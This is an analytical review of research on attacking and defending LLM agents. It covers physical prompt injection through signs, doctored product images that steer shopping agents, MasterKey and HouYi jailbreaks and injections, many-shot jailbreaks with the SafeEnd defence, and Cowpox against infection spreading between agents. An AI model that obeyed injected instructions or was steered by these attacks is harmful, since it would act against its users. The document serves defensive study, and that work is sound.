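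An attacker can target a robot by placing text where its camera will see it. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put printed instructions on ordinary objects such as paper bags and posters, without knowing what the user would ask the robot to do. In simulations, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time. On a real ground vehicle given navigation tasks, it succeeded between 80% and 98% of the time across six models. All six were well behind the current models by 2026.

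Larger signs worked much more often. In the simulated city, a sign that filled 13% of the picture worked at least 72% of the time on every model in the size test. At 5%, it worked in 22% of trials or fewer on four of the six models, and at 3% the success rates ranged from 0 to 8%. A trial counted as a success whenever the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen word, so these rates don't measure how often a moving robot would have an accident.

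The remaining way to attack an agent is through messages from other agents. The household agent may accept whatever information about stock and prices the supermarket's agent sends. Zhang also warns that one compromised agent can infect those it works with, and the group has proposed a remedy for this.

### Judging whether a threat is practical

At the end of the June 2025 talk, Zhang raises the open problem of how to judge whether a threat is practical, for example by how well an attack hides in the physical world and how feasible it is to implement. The high success rates in these papers do not establish either.

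Yang and colleagues identified 144 possible combinations of source, form, target and consequence for attacks on phone agents. They graded the feasibility of each as already done, done on other kinds of agent, easy to build, or hard to build, and judged 34 feasible. The scale measures whether the technique exists, so an attack can be graded easy to build even if no one would profit from it.

The heartbeat paper compares routes into an agent by how much effort they take and how likely the user is to notice the attack. The researchers rated attacks through social platforms as low-effort and hard to notice, because the attacker posts once and waits. Email also takes little effort, but the attacker has to reach a particular person, who may read the message. The researchers based these ratings on worst-case assumptions and did not measure effort or detection.

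Some evidence suggests that attacks using signs are hard to hide, which helps the defender. Ling and colleagues had ten volunteers rate how readable the text was in the robot's pictures. The volunteers gave it five out of five at the sizes where the attack worked best, and two at the smallest size, where the attack mostly failed in the city. Passers-by can also read a sign that a robot can read, and a poster telling a robot to stop would look out of place in a street.

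Of all these attacks, the doctored product picture looks the most practical. The seller already controls the picture and stands to profit, and the harm is done once the agent buys the product. The user receives something that roughly matches the request and may never learn that a better product was available. But the near-perfect results come from a handful of staged cases. In the larger test on recorded tasks, the same type of attack steered one agent 27% of the time, or 57% with long-term memory. Those rates would still be high enough to be useful to a dishonest seller.

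## Which defences the group recommends

In the MasterKey paper, Deng and colleagues advise chatbot providers to strengthen their models' alignment, perhaps through supervised training, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. They also recommend better moderation filters, with input sanitisation to clean or reject suspicious text before the model reads it. They say filters should analyse context as well as keywords, because an attacker can disguise a forbidden word. Finally, they recommend that providers automate stress tests of their own chatbots to find weaknesses before attackers do.

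The team tested none of these measures, so the case for them depends on the attack results. Those results best support input sanitisation and context analysis, since Bard and Bing Chat seemed to check only their answers, partly for forbidden words, and MasterKey's prompts got past both chatbots. The case for more alignment training is weaker, because every chatbot in the study already had some and the paper has no evidence that more would hold up against unfamiliar prompts. Stress testing is the easiest recommendation to act on, because a provider could run a tool like MasterKey against its own chatbot before release.

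### Defences that add text to the input

Application developers usually can't retrain the model they rent, but they control the text they send to it. In 2023, the HouYi team tried six simple defences that other people had proposed for such developers:

- warn the model about the text that follows
- put the user's text before the developer's instructions, so that the instructions come last
- put instructions on both sides of the user's text
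- enclose the user's text between random strings of characters
- enclose it in tags
- ask a separate model whether the input looks like an attack

HouYi got past all the defences tested. The paper gives no success rates for this test, so some of the defences may still have made the attack harder. David C thinks marking external text as data can help in this limited way, but warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

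A later defence, SafeEnd, also only adds text but did much better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which lists Tianwei Zhang last of nine authors, studied an attack that fills a conversation with invented examples of a model answering harmful questions before asking one more. SafeEnd adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's question.

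The group tested SafeEnd against the many-shot attack, a variant of it, and two attacks that steer a conversation over several turns, using two sets of harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, SafeEnd cut the attacks' average success rate from 76.7% to 2.8%, while two defences that retrain the model left it at about 30% and 33%. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to each answer and barely affected ordinary performance. On one test of excessive caution, the model refused 9.2% of harmless questions, up from 9.0%.

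SafeEnd reduced the many-shot attack's success rate on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro from about 10% to between 4% and 5%. It had a larger effect on conversational attacks against these models. In a GPT-4o test, the success rate of one such attack fell from 100% to zero.

Chen and colleagues explain the many-shot attack as a kind of temporary training. As they added harmful examples, the model's internal activity on the same final question moved steadily away from the pattern that goes with refusing. They argue that each example acts roughly like a small training step in a harmful direction, and that the refusal at the end acts like a strong step back. But their derivation assumes this analogy, by defining the activity after reading the examples as what a training step would produce, and then works out the consequences.

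The effect of placement also fits this explanation poorly. If the steps simply added up, the refusal should help wherever it stood. On one set of requests, the many-shot attack succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the conversation, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. In a model like Llama, later text also cannot change how the model has already processed earlier text, so a refusal placed after the question cannot move the model's representation of the question back. Perhaps a recent refusal simply makes the model more likely to refuse again when the request is harmful.

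SafeEnd could still be useful even if the explanation given for it is wrong. The larger worry is that it always uses the same example and its code is public, but the main comparison tested it only against attacks designed without it in mind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that 12 published defences, including detectors and specially trained models, mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them.

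### Three levels of defence

In the June 2025 slides, Zhang argues that the complexity of agents gives defenders more opportunities too, and sorts possible defences into three levels. Data-level defences control what reaches the model, model-level defences change the model itself, and system-level defences work through the software around it. The slides list options for three of the four places where Zhang locates threats:

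| Level | Against prompt injection | Against a poisoned database | Against hostile screens and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Tell the model to ignore other instructions; use structured queries; reword or re-split the input | Control access; filter suspicious content; review submissions | Detect suspicious input; transform it to remove harmful elements |
| Model | Train it to put privileged instructions first | Encourage it to notice when an answer relies on malicious content | Train it on attack examples; combine several models |
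| System | Use another model to detect attacks; check action plans; apply control flow integrity; isolate the application | Watch for sudden changes in output or retrieval; draw on several databases | Look for readings that are inconsistent across space and time |

Zhang does not rank these options or compare their costs. Telling the model to ignore other instructions and using another model as a detector closely resemble two of the defences that HouYi bypassed in 2023. They may still stop careless attackers, but Zhang lists them on equal terms with measures that work quite differently.

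Structured queries put the developer's instructions and the user's text in separately marked parts of the input. The marks help only if the model has learned to obey instructions in one part and treat the other as material to work on. So although Zhang places structured queries at the data level, they also depend on training.

Access control on a database is more rigid because ordinary software controls who may read or add a record, and no wording can change its rules. It could stop a stranger from adding a recipe to the household agent's collection, but it would not have stopped the false memories in the OpenClaw experiment, because the agent had permission to write its own notes.

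One model-level defence is to train the model to rank its developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything on a web page. If a recipe page tells the household agent to buy a particular brand of cream, the agent should treat that sentence as page content rather than an instruction. This training helps when the model recognises the conflict, but the ranking is a learned tendency, like a chatbot's habit of refusing, so an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

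System-level defences don't have to rely on the model's judgement. If a meal planner's model proposes a plan that includes deleting a database, a program could reject it, whatever led the model to propose it. Monitoring can also help because, as David C points out, attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can reveal them early. HouYi refines its inputs in this way, so a developer who kept good logs might have noticed it.

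### Holding an agent to its plan

Control flow integrity comes from conventional software security. An attacker who exploits a memory error can make a program jump between steps in an order its author never intended. Control flow integrity defines the permitted jumps in advance and stops the program if it attempts any other.

Zhang's slides name the technique but don't explain how it would work for an agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called plan-then-execute. The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the surrounding software allows only those calls. For example, if a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot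 add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

The household agent's plan might be to check the fridge, search the supermarket's site and order what is missing. If control flow integrity held the agent to that plan, text on a product page could not make it email the family's address to a stranger. A doctored product picture could still make it order the wrong cream, because choosing a product is part of the plan. Control flow integrity would therefore not stop what is probably the most practical attack in the group's research.

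It also does little against a malicious user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that plan-then-execute does not prevent injections in the user's own prompt, because the agent makes its plan from that prompt. Yet Zhang lists control flow integrity as a defence against prompt injection, and the main example in the slides is HouYi, an attack in which the user is the attacker.

Other designs suit that case better. An agent can choose from a fixed list of actions without reading the results. Alternatively, the system can turn the user's request into a database query and remove the original wording before the model writes its reply. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slips in an instruction to offer a huge discount, the instruction doesn't reach the model that writes the quote.

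One design takes isolation further than a fixed plan by using two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The quarantined model might find an email address in a document and store it under a label. The privileged model can then address a message to that label, and ordinary software fills in the address without showing it to the privileged model. CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, extends this design by having the privileged model write a short program that handles untrusted material.

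These designs restrict what an agent can do. If the supermarket has run out of cream, an agent with a fixed plan cannot try another shop unless the plan allows for it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this restriction because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of language models. Zhang lists how to provide such guarantees as an open problem at the end of the slides. If Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are right, the guarantees will have to come mostly from Zhang's system level, and developers will have to give up some of what makes a general agent attractive.

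### Advice for people who run agents

Official advice also favours limiting what an agent can do. David C recommends safeguards that constrain a system's actions over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model, and passes on the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the developer would give the stranger.

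The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) reached similar conclusions about OpenClaw. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), the agency tells organisations to give agents as little access as possible and to use several narrow agents instead of one with broad powers. It also says a person should approve payments, deletions of critical data and other high-stakes actions, with the approval enforced by the system, "not just prompt-layer instructions". A payment system that waits for a person's approval does not depend on what the agent has read, unlike an instruction to ask first, which is only more text for the model.

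Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people who are tired or overloaded may approve unsafe actions. If an agent asks before every small purchase, its owner will probably get into the habit of clicking yes, so human approval works best for a few important actions.

CSA also says that after a compromise, an organisation should rebuild the agent, including its long-term memory where relevant, from a known good state instead of just restarting it. This would remove false notes like those in the OpenClaw experiment, which a restart would leave in place, but somebody has to notice the compromise first.

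The advisory barely covers training or structured queries. This is only weak evidence against those methods, because its readers run agents and mostly cannot retrain the models inside them. For wider guidance, the advisory refers readers to CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), which the agency released for public consultation as an addendum to its guidelines on AI systems.

### Cowpox and infections between agents

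An agent that stays within its permissions can still pass something harmful to another agent. In 2024, researchers demonstrated this with Agent Smith, an attack on groups of agents that exchange pictures. Each agent keeps an album of pictures and uses its recent conversations to choose which one to discuss. The attacker alters one picture so that agents choose it unusually often and produce harmful text when they see it. That text enters their recent conversations, which makes them choose the picture again and pass it on.

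Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, use a simple model of an epidemic to describe the spread. (Tianwei Zhang is the last of the eight authors.) Let $r$ be the infected share of agents, $\beta$ the chance that an infected agent infects its partner, and $\gamma$ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Then

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{\beta r(1-r)}{2} - \gamma r$$

The formula divides by two because only half the agents receive a picture in each round. If $\beta$ is greater than $2\gamma$, the infected share of agents settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$; otherwise the infection dies out. With an 80% chance of infection and a 10% chance of recovery, for example, the share would settle at three quarters. A defender therefore needs to lower $\beta$ or raise $\gamma$.

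Cowpox does both with a few guard agents, which chat like the others:

1. After answering a question about a picture, a guard asks a language model whether its own answer is harmful. It varies the wording of this check so that an attacker cannot easily prepare for it.
2. If the answer seems harmful, the guard makes a replacement picture, or "cure", either by altering the harmful picture further or by adapting a harmless one.
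3. It tunes the cure so that agents with harmful text in their recent conversations will choose it ahead of the harmful picture.
4. The guard puts the cure in its own album and passes it on in ordinary conversation.
5. Infected agents begin to choose the cure, and the harmful text drops out of their recent conversations. Healthy agents that hold the cure are protected until they discard it.

The researchers simulated 128 agents, four of them guards, against four versions of the attack. By round 50, 0% to 3% of agents were infected, compared with 94% to 99% without guards. According to Zhang's slides, Cowpox can "quickly recover the system to the original safe state". But the infection peaked at 55% to 78% of agents, and it took 35 to 40 rounds to fall to 10%. By round 32, at least 84% of agents had been infected at some point.

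Cowpox is much better at ending an outbreak than at preventing one. A guard cannot make a cure until it has received the harmful picture, and by then the picture has usually spread. Using 16 guards lowered the peak, but about 40% of agents were still infected at that point. Late recovery may be enough for agents that only talk, but it cannot undo an agent's spending or restore a file it has deleted.

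The detector is weak: it is only 84.7% accurate when it checks an answer once. Wu and colleagues report a 12.5% false negative rate and a 2.8% false positive rate, but these figures and the accuracy add up to exactly 100%, so they are apparently shares of all the answers tested. If so, the detector missed more than 12.5% of the harmful answers. Cowpox can work despite this because guards usually see the same harmful picture several times and need to catch it only once.

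Wu and colleagues also give a proof that the infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the harmful picture reinfects cured ones. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that agents never forget their conversations or recover on their own. They argue that a suitable cure always exists, because a cure only has to be chosen often, while an attacker's picture must also cause harm. This gives the defender an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that a guard will find the cure in time.

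The researchers tested an attacker who knew about Cowpox, obtained the cure and built a new harmful picture from it. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. This is encouraging, but they tested only one counterattack, and the paper doesn't describe an attacker who tried to fool the detector.

All the agents in the simulation also used the same model and the same method of choosing pictures. Wu and colleagues point out that this makes infection easier. It probably makes curing easier too, since a cure tuned for one agent also suits the others. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one environment and that other systems would need a modified version of the defence. The guards also tended to circulate the same one or two cures, which could make the agents' conversations repetitive.

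### Testing, and the limits of policy

In the April 2025 talk, Zhang's only argument for concentrating on technical solutions was that policies "cannot solve the problem entirely". That is hard to dispute, since a rule against harmful output doesn't make a model refuse. But policy and technical work overlap more than Zhang implied. For example, CSA's advisory is a government document that consists largely of technical instructions.

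The talk focused on testing, which Zhang values because it measures how readily a model produces harmful content, exposes weaknesses and guides fixes. Zhang wants a benchmark, or standard test, to have high-quality and, more importantly, diverse data. Its metrics should be accurate and comprehensive, and it should lead to lightweight fixes that are easy to deploy. Ideally, one largely automatic system would connect the data, metrics and fixes.

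Zhang then qualified some of these aims. A single framework for every kind of safety test is attractive but unnecessary, because unifying them creates its own difficulties and researchers can choose among separate tools. Tests should be modular so that designers can add new threats. People should stay involved even where automation is possible, since human judgement is sometimes more convincing. Metrics are hard to validate, so researchers need strong reasons for the ones they choose, though subjective reasons are sometimes acceptable.

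The advice about metrics applies to the group's own work. MasterKey's success rate measures how often safeguards fail but not how much harm results. The Cowpox results show a low share infected at the end but a high share infected at some point, and a reader who saw only one of these figures would misjudge the defence. Separate tools also make results hard to compare. By June, Zhang was listing the standardisation of target systems and solutions as an open problem.

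A convincing test of a defence needs more than diverse data. Bing Chat would have looked almost secure against MasterKey's 85 old prompts, but new prompts worked about one time in seven. Zhang's call for tests that can take in new threats partly addresses this, but an up-to-date test can still lack attacks aimed at the particular defence. Someone has to study the defence and try to break it, and this is also where human involvement helps most. CSA asks organisations to do a modest version of this before they deploy an agent. It asks them to deliberately try to make the agent's safety controls fail, and to include checks in different scenarios that the agent stops and waits for a person.
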